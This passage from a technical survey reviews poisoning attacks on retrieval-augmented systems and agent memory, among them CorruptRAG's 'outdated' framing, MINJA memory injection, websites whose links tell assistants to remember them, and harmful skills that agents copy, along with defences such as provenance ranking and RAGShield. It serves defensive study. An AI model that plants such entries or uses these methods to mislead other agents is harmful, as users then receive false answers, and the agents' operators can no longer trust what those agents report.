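Comparing retrieved entries with one another doesn't help once planted entries outnumber the good ones. Suppose six entries give 45 days and four give 30. The retailer's rule could be 45 days, with the four entries planted by an adversary, or it could be 30 days, with the six planted. The retrieved set is identical in both cases, so any method that examines only the set must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. A method that promises to withstand a planted minority has to answer 45 days to be right in the first case, so it is wrong in the second.

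Better models and more computing don't change this. A one-against-one tie has the same problem. Choudhary and colleagues call the limit information-theoretic and conclude that only external ground truth can settle such cases. The retailer would need, for example, to call the policy team or check the figure in the payment system's settings.

Choudhary et al. and Tan et al. both argue that an adversary would rarely get a majority because planting so many entries would be too expensive. That may be true of web search, where an adversary has to push several sites to the top of Google's results. But the adversary needs a majority only of the retrieved entries, not of the whole knowledge base. Zou et al. got one with only five planted texts per question, and at a company that indexes support tickets, an adversary could plant five entries by filing five tickets. Retrieving more entries helps only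 if the knowledge base contains more good ones. If a retailer has only one page about refunds, retrieving more entries for a refund question would mostly add ones that don't answer it.

An operator can use the margin of a vote to decide when to distrust the result. If at most k' of the retrieved entries are planted, they can have changed the gap between two answers by at most 2k' votes, so they can't account for a lead of more than 2k'. The refund agent could pay automatically when 30 days leads by 8 to 0, since three planted entries could not have produced that result, and ask a clerk when the lead is 5 to 3, which a single planted entry could have made out of a 4 to 4 tie. On a wiki with one refund page, the lead is never more than 1 to 0, which one planted entry could also have produced, so the agent would have to ask about every refund.

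## Letting the agent search further and weigh conflicting entries

When one refund page gives 30 days and another gives 45, a vote over the first ten results ends in a tie. An agent that runs its own searches can search again in different words, open a whole page instead of one passage, and read the conflicting entries together before it decides. Suppose the retailer's agent finds both pages, then searches for recent changes to the refund period. It finds a staff notice that the first search missed, which announces a 30-day period.

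Reading entries together also brings back a risk that voting avoids, because one page can again persuade the model to ignore the others.

### Entries that discredit other entries

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, exploits that risk with a single planted entry per question. The entry mentions the right answer but calls it outdated, presents the adversary's answer as current, and contains no commands.

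Several pages giving 30 days would normally be evidence against a page giving 45. The strength of that evidence depends on a ratio:

P(the other pages give 30 days | the rule is now 45) / P(the other pages give 30 days | the rule is still 30)

If the retailer changed its rule last week, its older pages would still give 30 days, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and those pages hardly count against 45 days. An agent that believes the planted explanation will discount the pages that could correct its mistake, however carefully it weighs them. It has little reason to doubt the explanation, because companies change rules and leave old pages behind, as this retailer did with its 14-day page.

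On Natural Questions, one CorruptRAG entry among five retrieved texts made four OpenAI models give the wrong answer 85% to 97% of the time. A single text from the simpler of PoisonedRAG's two versions did so 52% to 69% of the time. Two familiar defences did little against CorruptRAG. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of texts with injected commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it also flagged 20% of clean texts. Adding correct texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 95% or more to about 80%.

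In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the bare claim with an invented account of why the answer had changed. This attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four small models. The tests used small collections, with as few as 115 genuine passages, and no defences.

### Four designs against one planted entry

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how much the design of the system affects its resistance to such an entry. The test used 921 factual questions from Natural Questions, all with a correct passage among the retriever's first ten results, and a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the model in all four designs:

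- Plain retrieval gives the model the top ten passages in one call.
- The searching agent can run as many searches as it likes, each returning ten passages, and can open single documents.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model read one passage each and answer. They then read one another's answers and revise their own, and a final call writes the reply.
- The whole-topic reader, a design called a Recursive Language Model, collects every passage from each article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to filter and compare them, and calls itself on parts of the text.

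Korn planted one entry per question, in two versions that gave the same wrong answer. The adversarial version followed CorruptRAG. The ordinary version was a plausible false passage of 80 to 120 words in the style of the genuine ones, with nothing added to help the retriever find it, so it can represent an honest mistake.

| Design | Right answers with nothing planted (%) | Adversarial entry succeeds (%) | Ordinary false passage succeeds (%) | Median time (seconds) | Estimated cost per question |
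|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.0 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 6.4 | $0.0004 |
| Searching agent | 92.4 | 43.8 | 14.9 | 11.0 | $0.0011 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 336.9 | $0.0229 |
| Whole-topic reader | 91.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 | 79.5 | $0.0630 |

Both success columns cover only the questions that a design answered correctly with nothing planted, since a wrong answer to any other question reveals little about the attack. For the debate system, that leaves about 520 questions, probably the easier ones. The column for the ordinary passage also excludes cases in which the passage never reached the model. The adversarial entry almost always reached the model, but the ordinary passage reached it for only about 62% of questions in three of the designs and 94.5% in the whole-topic reader.

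These conditions show how a design handles a false entry once it encounters one, but an operator also needs to know how often that happens. Over all 921 questions, the ordinary passage succeeded 11.4% of the time against the searching agent and 18.7% against the whole-topic reader, which collected more bad passages along with the good ones.

Repeated searching defended well against ordinary false passages but much less well against the adversarial entry. On questions where both the ordinary and adversarial versions reached the model, the adversarial wording raised the attack's success rate by about 30 points against the searching agent, nearly as much as against plain retrieval (32 points). Terms from the attack, such as "outdated", also appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 34% for plain retrieval. Korn suggests that searching gives the model more chances to pick up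 the adversary's wording. The agent may also repeat these terms more often because it describes its searches in its replies.

### Wrong answers and undecided ones

The success rates combine two outcomes that matter differently to an operator. Korn also had a model sort every reply into categories, and it agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384. With the adversarial entry in place, the percentages for all 921 questions were:

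| Design | Right | Offered several answers | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 16.5 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 72.6 |
| Searching agent | 51.5 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 29.3 |
| Debate | 26.8 | 52.2 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| Whole-topic reader | 69.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 29.2 |

The debate system gave a wrong answer only 1.5% of the time, but its attack success rate over all questions was 51.9%. Almost all of those successes must therefore be replies that included the adversary's answer without choosing it. The searching agent and the whole-topic reader gave wrong answers equally often. With nothing planted, the reader was wrong on 6.8% of questions and the agent on 2.3%, so the attack caused somewhat more of the agent's errors than of the reader's. Still, the gap between their attack success rates, 43.8% for the agent and 24.4% for the reader, comes largely from replies in which the agent left the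 conflict open. A refund agent that reports a conflict can hand the request to a clerk, which costs the retailer much less than a wrong payment.

Even with nothing planted, the debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions, offering several answers to 29.6% and none to 11.7%. In one attacked case, seven copies of the model supported the right answer and one supported the planted answer, but the system's final answer listed both as possible. The system was Korn's rebuild of an earlier one, MADAM-RAG. It used a different model and showed the copies one another's raw replies instead of summaries, so the original might do better.

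Once the planted passage had reached the debate system, its adversarial wording did not make the attack more effective. Only one copy of the model read the claim that the other sources were outdated, much as when copies vote.

### Dilution or better comparison

Korn gives two possible reasons for the whole-topic reader's lead. The planted entry was one passage among about 2,600 instead of one among ten, so the genuine passages may have outweighed it. The code that compares passages may also have helped the model reason better about the conflict. The experiment changed the amount of text and the method of reading at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

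A fair control would give plain retrieval the same 2,600 passages, but about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. A model that accepts a million tokens would make this control possible. Some evidence already suggests that the number of passages alone doesn't explain the result. CorruptRAG's success hardly changed when the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30, though 30 is far short of 2,600. The whole-topic reader also did no better than the searching agent against ordinary false passages, despite reading far more text.

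If the whole-topic reader's advantage came mostly from dilution, it would lose most of that advantage on the retailer's wiki, which has one refund page rather than thousands of passages on refunds. All four designs might also do worse on company facts, because GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the Wikipedia answers in training.

### Agents that stop searching too soon

An agent that can search further does not always do so. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built small artificial internets about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls and the true articles were still available. It made 6.6 calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. In a small sample, people using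 the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

The models in that test are old, but newer ones failed in a similar way on records more like a company's files. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses 100 tasks, such as finding which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered every March shipment on time. The agent has to combine certificates, shipment logs and similar records, because no single document states the answer. Adding one summary with a false answer, such as the wrong supplier, cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. Agents that adopted the false answer had searched less, and some had already retrieved the records that disproved it.

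These results look much worse than the 14.9% for ordinary false passages in Korn's test, most likely because the Wikipedia passages there state the right answer as plainly as the planted passage states the wrong one. In *DRNOISE*, only the false answer is easy to find. An agent therefore has a better chance with a single clear policy page than with a rule it has to piece together from tickets and logs.

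*DRNOISE* also includes a formula for a simple worst case. Suppose an agent needs m further steps to disprove a false claim, and at each step it has a probability s of stopping and accepting the claim. Then

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of five steps, it gives the false answer 67% of the time. A larger search budget doesn't help once the agent has stopped. The operator can instead make a few important checks mandatory, for instance with a payment tool that won't run until the agent has read the refund limit in the payment system's settings.

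### Checking without changing the answer

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on shopping questions. The agents searched 72,039 real web pages, plus pages the researchers had added to promote invented brands. The researchers presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent proof such as ratings and certificates. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent recommended an invented brand after encountering a planted page about it, with and without a warning about such pages in the prompt.

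| Model | Bare assertion | Guide or review | Apparent proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, warned | 17.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, warned | 33.3 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| Kimi K3, warned | 10.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Searching repeatedly instead of once reduced recommendations of invented brands in the two models tested this way, but the agents became little better at identifying the unreliable evidence. Explicit reasoning helped the same two models more clearly. With the warning in place, it cut Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 43.3% to 23.5% and Kimi K3's from 30.1% to 21.3%.

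Across all ten models, the warning raised the share of cases in which agents checked a brand from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that nobody had planted. Agents checked equally often for all three kinds of page, but they changed their minds less when the pages were more convincing. Recommendations of invented brands rose from 28.6% for bare assertions to 38.6% for pages with apparent proof.

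Models do better when checking is the whole task. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given evidence that contradicted 1,390 false claims, labelled 83% of the claims fake and only three real. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models with web search judged all 5,933 misleading documents false. The researchers kept only documents that all five had rejected, so this result doesn't measure the models' accuracy. But three of the same models ran most of the research agents in the study. When one such document entered their search results, the agents adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, compared with no reports when the document was absent.

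An operator could therefore use a separate model call whose only task is to check a claim before the agent uses it. Zhu and colleagues tried a related defence, in which a second agent verified each claim in the finished report. This reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, including the planted documents.

Most of these tests used fixed entries that were not adapted to the agent's searches. According to *KidnapRAG* (2026), agents that search several times resist entries written for systems that search only once, but an adversary can plant entries that redirect the agent's searches step by step.

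### Telling the model to abstain

Operators often instruct models to answer only if the retrieved text contains enough information. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this instruction on three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a plausible wrong answer and the other four contained no answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one.

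The instruction made the models judge whether the information was sufficient, and the false passage seemed sufficient. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

Setiawan then compared each answer with the model's answer from memory and made the system abstain if the two conflicted. That cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the system also abstained on about half of the questions the model had answered correctly from good passages. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the system keeps the answer from the passage, as it would for the retailer's refund rule. On one set of questions, the smallest model had no answer from memory 95% of the time, and the check had almost no effect.

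Larger models may be better at judging when to abstain, but Lai and Huang's results on news from after the training cutoff suggest that size alone won't solve the problem for private facts.

### Cost and delay

At Korn's estimated prices, 10,000 refund questions would cost about $4 with plain retrieval, $11 with the searching agent, $229 with debate and $630 with the whole-topic reader. The searching agent is worth the extra $7 if it prevents one wrong $60 refund. The whole-topic reader would have to prevent about ten more wrong refunds than the searching agent to cover its extra cost. It could do that only against entries like CorruptRAG's, since it was no better against ordinary false passages.

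Delay may matter more than price. A customer in a live chat will accept an 11-second wait more readily than an 80-second one, though 80 seconds is fine for a request sent by email. The debate system took more than five minutes, but part of that delay is avoidable because its copies ran one after another.

In the shopping tests, the warning added 1.8 tool calls per question and raised token use by about a quarter on average. It also made all ten models' answers slightly less useful, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost no resistance from it. An operator should test such a warning on the model in use before relying on it.

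### Facts with nothing outside to check against

Searching further doesn't help when there is no other evidence to find. On a wiki with one genuine refund page and one planted page, a second search returns the same two pages, and the public web may contain nothing about an internal rule. An agent that looked for independent evidence about the invented brands would likewise find no mention of them, rather than a page exposing the fraud.

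A claim that a rule has changed still implies things the agent can check. If the retailer really moved to 45 days, somebody should have changed the limit in the payment system, and the system should soon contain refunds paid between day 31 and day 45. An adversary who can edit a wiki page usually can't change that limit or create those refunds. The *DRNOISE* results suggest that agents often won't consult such records on their own, so the software should fetch them and show them alongside the page.

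Sometimes there are no such records, and the agent has to decide whether to ask a person. Suppose a customer requests a $60 refund on day 40. Asking a clerk costs $20, while paying the refund loses $60 if the page giving a 45-day limit is false. Asking is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the page is false exceeds 20/60, or one in three. If one page supports the 45-day limit, another contradicts it, and there is no other evidence, the chance is closer to one in two, so asking is cheaper.

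A supplier's new bank account is harder to verify because the company has no record of earlier payments to it. Somebody has to phone the supplier, using a number from an old invoice instead of the one on the page that lists the new account.

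## Judging an entry by its source, including entries that agents write

Staff who phone a supplier on the number from an old invoice trust that number because of its source. An agent can judge entries the same way if its knowledge base records their provenance, meaning where each entry came from, who changed it and when. An adversary can't improve an entry's provenance by writing more convincing text.

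In Bayes' rule, provenance sets the odds that an entry is right before anyone reads it. Suppose the policy team's pages give the right refund period 95% of the time and customers' remarks in tickets do so 60% of the time. A policy page gives 30 days and a ticket gives 45. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of 30 days are

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 12.7 to 1

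A vote would count one entry on each side and call it a tie.

### Records that a company can keep

| Record or rule | Effect on the refund page | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Only the policy team can edit it | An edit from a team member's stolen account |
| Review before publication | A second person approves each change | An error that both people believe |
| Digital signature | Software rejects text that changed after signing | A false page signed by its real author |
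| Version history | Shows when 30 became 45, and under whose account | A page that was wrong from the start |
| Expiry date | The page drops out unless somebody renews it | A false page that is still in date |
| Rank of authority | The policy page outranks a ticket | A false policy page |

Expiry is the only measure in the table aimed at the 14-day page, because the right people wrote that page and nobody altered it. But if a policy team forgets to renew the correct page, expiry leaves the agent without a refund rule.

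A gentler version lets confidence fade. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If nothing confirms the fact for a time Δt, the probabilities drift towards equality:

p_t(v) = λ^Δt × p_0(v) + (1 − λ^Δt) / n

Here n is the number of possible values and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of the decay. Suppose the memory once assigned a 95% probability to 14 days, one of four possible periods. When λ^Δt has fallen to one half, the probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 60%, and the agent could ask a clerk before refusing a customer. The operator has to choose λ for each kind of fact, because a staff rota goes out of date much faster than a refund rule.

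### How RAGShield treats a new document

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, combines several of these records in a design for government agencies that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The idea comes from software companies, which sign their updates so that a computer can refuse a forged one. A document goes through five steps:

1. The software strips out invisible characters and hidden text. It blocks the document if more than 20% of the text disappears.
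2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text, and checks a signature that covers the hash, the source and the time. The author makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing one character changes the hash, so the old signature no longer fits.
3. It gives the document a rank τ according to its source. Laws and regulations get 1.0, agency publications 0.8, audit reports 0.6, public comments 0.3 and unsigned text 0.1.
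4. It compares the new document's vector with those of existing documents. It flags a document that resembles an authoritative one without nearly matching it, one that few existing documents resemble, and one that lies far from the usual text on its topic.
5. When somebody asks a question, the retriever multiplies each entry's similarity score by τ^α, where α sets how much rank matters. Legal and medical questions also require a rank of at least 0.8, and financial ones 0.6.

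With α at 1, a ticket with a similarity of 0.90 and a rank of 0.3 scores 0.27. A policy page with a similarity of 0.80 and a rank of 0.8 scores 0.64, so it comes first even though its wording matches the question less closely.

Patil estimates that the checks would take about ten minutes for 100,000 documents. Persuading people to sign is harder, as most government documents have no signature today. As a fallback, the design caps an unsigned page's rank according to how well the software can verify the page. The cap is 0.5, for instance, if the software can confirm only that the page came from the right web address. Patil has not built this part.

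### What the checks caught

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 planted documents and 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Adversary | No defence | Signature and hidden-text checks | Comparison with existing documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
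| Outsider using hidden text | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who also knows the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures did nothing against insiders. The comparison alone stopped every attack in the table, so the experiment doesn't show that signatures added protection. Patil keeps them because they give a firm guarantee against outsiders, whereas the comparison relies on thresholds.

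The comparison failed when an insider edited existing pages. Patil changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The software compares only new documents with the collection, so it never examined these passages. It would probably have passed them anyway, because step 4 treats any similarity above 0.92 as a near match rather than a possible contradiction, and the vectors before and after the edit had an average similarity of 0.9964. An insider could therefore copy the 30-day page, change the figure to 45 and save it as a new page, and the original would count as support for it. Patil reports that the comparison did catch new documents with small changes, such as a tax deduction of $15,500 instead of $15,000, most likely because their wording differed in other ways too.

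The comparison also needs a mostly clean collection to begin with. It stopped every attack when 2% of the existing documents were bad, but 5.7% of attacks succeeded when 5% were bad, and 12.9% when 10% were. The reported false-alarm rate of zero was measured on ordinary questions, so it is weak evidence about how the software treats genuine new rules. The software flags documents that cover the same subject as an existing page in different words, and a real announcement that the refund period has changed from 14 days to 30 would do that too. The experiment also used a simpler substitute for real signatures.

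Patil offers a formula for a collection in which a share p of the documents has valid signatures and the adversary can't forge one:

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × attack success rate without the defence

The formula correctly gives a limit of zero when every document is signed, but it is too optimistic for mixed collections. With 99% of documents signed, it predicts a hundredfold reduction. However, an adversary chooses where to plant entries, and five unsigned tickets about refunds could be enough to mislead an agent that still reads tickets. Forbidding the agent from taking the refund period from any unsigned entry, as RAGShield's minimum rank for financial questions does, is more useful than raising the signed share from 90% to 99%.

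### Valid signatures on false pages

A valid signature proves that somebody with a particular key approved exactly this text. It leaves open whether the text is true.

Suppose an expert on the policy team means to type 30 but types 45, then signs the page. The signature is valid, the author has the authority to set the rule, and the version history shows an ordinary edit. Software that checks provenance will trust the page completely. A second person who reads the change before publication might catch the error, and comparing the page with the limit in the payment system would catch it.

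A thief who uses the expert's account to make the same change can also sign it if the key is stored in the account. If signing requires a physical device that the expert carries, a stolen password isn't enough. The version history can also help, because the software can notify the expert of every change, and the expert will know that this one isn't theirs.

An insider who changes the figure on purpose will confirm the notice. The remaining protection is a rule that somebody from another team, such as finance, must also sign changes to payment limits. Patil argues that provenance helps even when it fails to stop an insider, and expresses this as

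P(defence) = D + (1 − D) × P(identifying the author later)

where D is the chance that the content checks catch the document. The record does make it easier to find the culprit, and that may deter some people. But the formula gives the same credit for identifying an author afterwards as for stopping the entry, and by then the retailer may have paid a month of wrong refunds.

### How an agent's note loses its origin

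The records above identify the source of a claim only if the author of the entry is also the source. With agents, that is often not the case. Suppose the support agent condenses the customer's ticket about a 45-day refund period into the note "Refund period: 45 days". The agent had permission to write the note, its signature is valid, and the version history starts with the agent. These records correctly show that the agent wrote the note, but not that the claim came from the customer. The same thing happens when a research agent saves a claim from a website as a finding.

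The labels that track values inside a running agent can also record a note's origin, but only if the software saves them with the note. Patil, like FIDES, gives mixed text the worst label of anything that went into it. This is safe but imprecise, because an agent that has opened one web page could then write only low-ranked notes for the rest of the task, even about the policy team's own pages.

Singh shows that a claim's wording is a poor substitute for its missing origin. One version of the memory estimated each claim's reliability from its language, giving less weight to "I think" than to a flat statement. On honest but conflicting evidence, this version scored 100 on Singh's test, against 67 for a memory that kept the latest value. But it gave a confidently worded falsehood a reliability of 0.96. When there are two possible values, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds in its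 favour by r / (1 − r), so that one falsehood multiplies them by 24.

Singh therefore caps each claim's reliability by its source:

reliability = min(reliability of the source, reliability suggested by the wording)

The cap limits the weight of a stranger's claim to the trust placed in the stranger, however confident the claim is. When an adversary flooded the memory with repeated false claims, the capped memory never gave the false value, while simpler memories always did. At a cap of 0.5, repeating a claim doesn't change its odds, but at 0.6 each repeat multiplies them by 1.5, so 20 repeats treated as independent evidence would produce odds of more than 3,000 to 1. A cap above 0.5 is therefore not enough unless the memory also counts repeats from one source only once.

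The defence works only if the software tracks a claim's origin through every rewrite. Singh describes this requirement but has not implemented it. Without this tracking, the customer's claim of 45 days would enter the memory with the reliability assigned to the support agent.

### Bad memories that act later

Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry into the notes that an agent keeps between conversations. The entry can cause harm weeks later, to someone who never saw the original text. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. Their attack, MINJA, uses ordinary conversations with an agent that shares one memory among all users. The agent saves misleading records from those conversations and later retrieves them when answering someone else. In a medical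 example, this leads the agent to look up the wrong patient's data.

The tests covered agents for shopping, health records and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents saved the bad records 98.2% of the time, and the records led to the intended wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time. Such agents commonly use the user's own feedback to decide whether to save a record, so an adversary using the agent can approve their own bad records. Giving each customer a separate memory would block this attack, although an adversary could still break into the victim's account.

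In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) doubted that the attack would work as well against a memory already in use. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding six correct records beforehand, two of them about the targeted patient, cut the rates to 6.67% and 0%. The rates probably fell because the correct records resembled the victim's question more closely, so the agent retrieved those or followed their example. This fits the earlier finding that planted entries do worse when correct ones compete with them.

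The evidence is thin because the test used 50 wordings of the attack but only one pair of patients and one question. If nobody has asked about a patient or customer before, there are no correct records to compete with the malicious ones, as with the empty memory.

Forcepoint's warning concerns a web page instead of a user. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a simulated case in which a travel assistant reads an advisory with hidden text naming a fake company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company. Checking the prompt at that point would reveal nothing hostile, because it contains only the user's question and a note the assistant wrote itself.

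### Websites that ask assistants to remember them

Most real attempts to plant memories have been marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a request already typed in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source or to recommend it. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

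Provenance checks give the wrong result when a link fills in the request, because the request reaches the assistant as the user's own input, and users are allowed to tell an assistant what to remember. The software would have to record that the text came from a link and ask the user before saving anything. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust its comments, which anyone can write. An operator who ranks sources should therefore rank a site's articles and comments separately.

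Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often they changed a recommendation. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant.

### Scoring a memory before saving it

Faizan proposes a risk score for each note that an agent tries to save. The score rises by 30 points for a request to change the agent's future behaviour, 30 for an outside contact that the company has never dealt with, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payment instructions. The source also counts, with unknown web pages rated as high risk and internal wikis as low. The software rejects high-scoring notes, quarantines them or asks the user to confirm them.

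The score works for the fake booking service, which is a new contact that contradicts the company's real one. A note that refunds take 45 days contains no request or contact. If the memory already holds the 30-day rule, the note gets 40 points for the contradiction, but so would a genuine rule change. If the memory holds no refund period, the note may get no points. Asking the user doesn't help if the user is the customer who wants a late refund. The low rating for internal wikis is also risky where agents write wiki pages from tickets. Faizan gives no test results.

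Defences that score memories for trust also need a well-chosen threshold. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built two such defences and found that a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or let subtle attacks through.

SAP, a business software company, runs a system of this kind for some of its internal teams' coding agents. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes the process: the contributor approves each note, a model rewrites it as a question and answer, and a security check looks for problems such as exposed passwords and unsafe code. By July 22, 2026, the system had turned 900 contributions into 1,144 memories. The security check never accepted an unsafe note in 168 test runs, although the developers wrote the test cases.

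Each memory also gets a trust score from 0 to 10, based on its examples, caveats, age and votes. The votes count through

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R the share in favour, C the value assumed before any votes and m the weight of that assumption. If C is 0.7 and m is 10, five votes against a memory and none for it lower B only to 0.47. This stops a few early votes from sinking a good memory, but it protects a bad one for just as long. A planted memory with a neat example would also start with a good score, being new. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a memory that is wrong but not suspicious may pass every check and reach other agents before enough people vote against it. Their engineers can at least test a coding tip before using it, whereas a wrong refund period produces no error message.

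### What a shared memory lets in

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues compared rules for deciding which claims should enter a memory shared by several agents. In each run, six agents read assigned sources over six rounds and proposed claims, and a rule decided which ones to admit. Another agent then answered a question from that memory alone. All the facts were invented, so no model could know them from training, and the researchers knew which sources had copied which.

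The table shows the percentages of false and true claims that four of the rules admitted, with agents running on a small open model and on Claude Opus 5.

| Rule | False, Qwen3.5-9B | True, Qwen3.5-9B | False, Claude Opus 5 | True, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the cited sources | 100 | 96.4 | 67.2 | 52.9 |
| A model judges each claim | 100 | 100 | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Two sources that are not near-copies | 30.6 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 10.8 |
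| Fresh support from an authoritative type of source | 16.1 | 48.1 | 12.0 | 34.8 |

Only the rule based on source type accepted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones. The rule requiring two separate sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. Li and colleagues also tested A-MemGuard, a published consistency check that looks for conflicts between a claim and its cited sources or existing memories. With three of the four models, it rejected at most 1% of false claims, because each false claim agreed with the false source it cited.

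In another test, a false source appeared together with a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the final agent repeated the false claim.

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Two sources that are not near-copies | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Authoritative type of source | 0 | 0 | 70 |
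| Perfect knowledge of who copied whom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule based on source type depended entirely on the label, so it admitted the reworded copy when the researchers labelled it as a register document. Even a rule with perfect knowledge of copying, which isn't available outside an experiment, admitted a false claim in 95% of runs when two sources made it independently.

When the memory held one false claim and no true one on the subject, the final agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. When the memory also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of cases, though it sometimes gave both values. All the cases with both claims came from scenarios where an authoritative confirmation arrived later, so a competing true claim might help less elsewhere.

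Asking agents to declare their sources doesn't reliably restore the missing records. The Claude agents declared 189 times that they were drawing on shared memory, while the Qwen agents never did.

### Agents that rewrite a harmful skill

The origin of a piece of code can disappear in the same way. Some coding agents save skills, which are small programs with a description, in a library and retrieve them for later tasks. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) put harmful skills into such libraries and gave agents on six models 153 software tasks each. The harmful code could spread without an agent running a planted skill. In 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, an agent used a planted skill as a pattern, wrote a new skill containing the same harmful code and saved it. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9 times as many harmful skills as the researchers had planted.

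Most defences judge the skill that the adversary submitted, so they can miss the copies that agents write. A list of banned names misses a copy because the agent chose a new name for it, and a signature check accepts it because the company's own agent wrote it. Three of the six models still produced copies after the planted skills were deleted. With Qwen3, agents were still writing harmful skills in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

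Adding a fixed instruction to the agent's system prompt not to copy such patterns cut the rate to 6.7% or less, with no significant drop in completed tasks. Wu and colleagues consider this a soft control that depends on the model, so they also quarantine each new skill until it is signed. An agent that writes runbooks by adapting old ones could plausibly spread a harmful step in the same way, so agent-written runbooks deserve the same quarantine.

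### An insider's remark in a successful record

Some systems use success as a test of quality and save records only of tasks that went well. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) shows how a malicious agent on the team can exploit this. Three agents discussed each question, and one of them was malicious. During earlier tasks, the malicious agent helped the team reach the right answer but also added a false remark about a later question. Because the team succeeded, the system saved the whole discussion and supplied it when the later question came up.

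The table gives the percentage of questions on which the team switched from a right answer to the insider's wrong one. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano.

| Question set | Insider states the falsehood during the discussion | Falsehood comes from a saved success and the insider points to it | Saved success only, insider absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.1 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
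| MedMCQA (medicine) | 11.9 | 79.1 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 3.6 | 32.5 | 22.9 |

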